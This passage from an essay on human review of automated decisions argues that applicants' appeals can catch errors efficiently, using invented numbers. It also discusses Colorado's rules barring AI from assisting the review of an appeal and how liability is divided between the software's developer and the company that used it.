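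### Review as a right to appeal

Defenders of human review can accept much of this and still reply that review has purposes besides catching errors. A rejected applicant may want to know who is responsible, explain circumstances missing from the data, and have someone reconsider the decision. These are reasons to involve a person even if that person is no more accurate than the software.

Appeals can also catch errors efficiently, because the people affected often know things that a reviewer does not. Suppose software rejects 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and a reviewer who looks at every rejection reverses 40 of the wrong ones. Now suppose that the company reviews only appeals, and that half of the wrongly rejected applicants appeal along with a tenth of the others. That makes 50 + 90 = 140 reviews. If the applicants' evidence allows the reviewer to recognise 80% of the errors,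 the company again reverses 40 wrong rejections, with about a seventh of the reviews. (The numbers are invented.)

In the earlier example, the applicant's appeal makes one part of an otherwise uncheckable score easy to check. A reviewer can use her employers' letters to refute the software's count of her experience without reassessing the whole application.

Appeals work only for people who know something is wrong. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the Colorado rules, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill argues that applicants must be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong with it. An applicant who learns only that she scored 41 can't tell which letters to send. Someone who faces the kind of discrimination in the Joint Research Centre's experiment may find no mistake in her own data. Appeals also miss errors in people's favour,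 since nobody complains about getting a loan they should have been refused.

*Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that the state's August draft barred the reviewer of an appeal from using automated decision-making technology. According to Staney, the adopted rules provide that AI "may not assist" in the review. This prevents a company from answering a complaint about one score with another score. A ban on all AI help would also rule out a tool that finds the employment dates in a long application, which a reviewer could confirm at a glance.

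Green's concern about blame applies to appeals too. A reviewer who has no power to change the software will keep reversing the same mistake, and may be blamed for any that go uncorrected. The Colorado General Assembly's act reduces this risk in discrimination cases. Courts divide fault between the software's developer and the company that used it, according to each one's share in the violation. A contract generally can't shift that liability between them, and neither can defend itself by saying it used an automated system.
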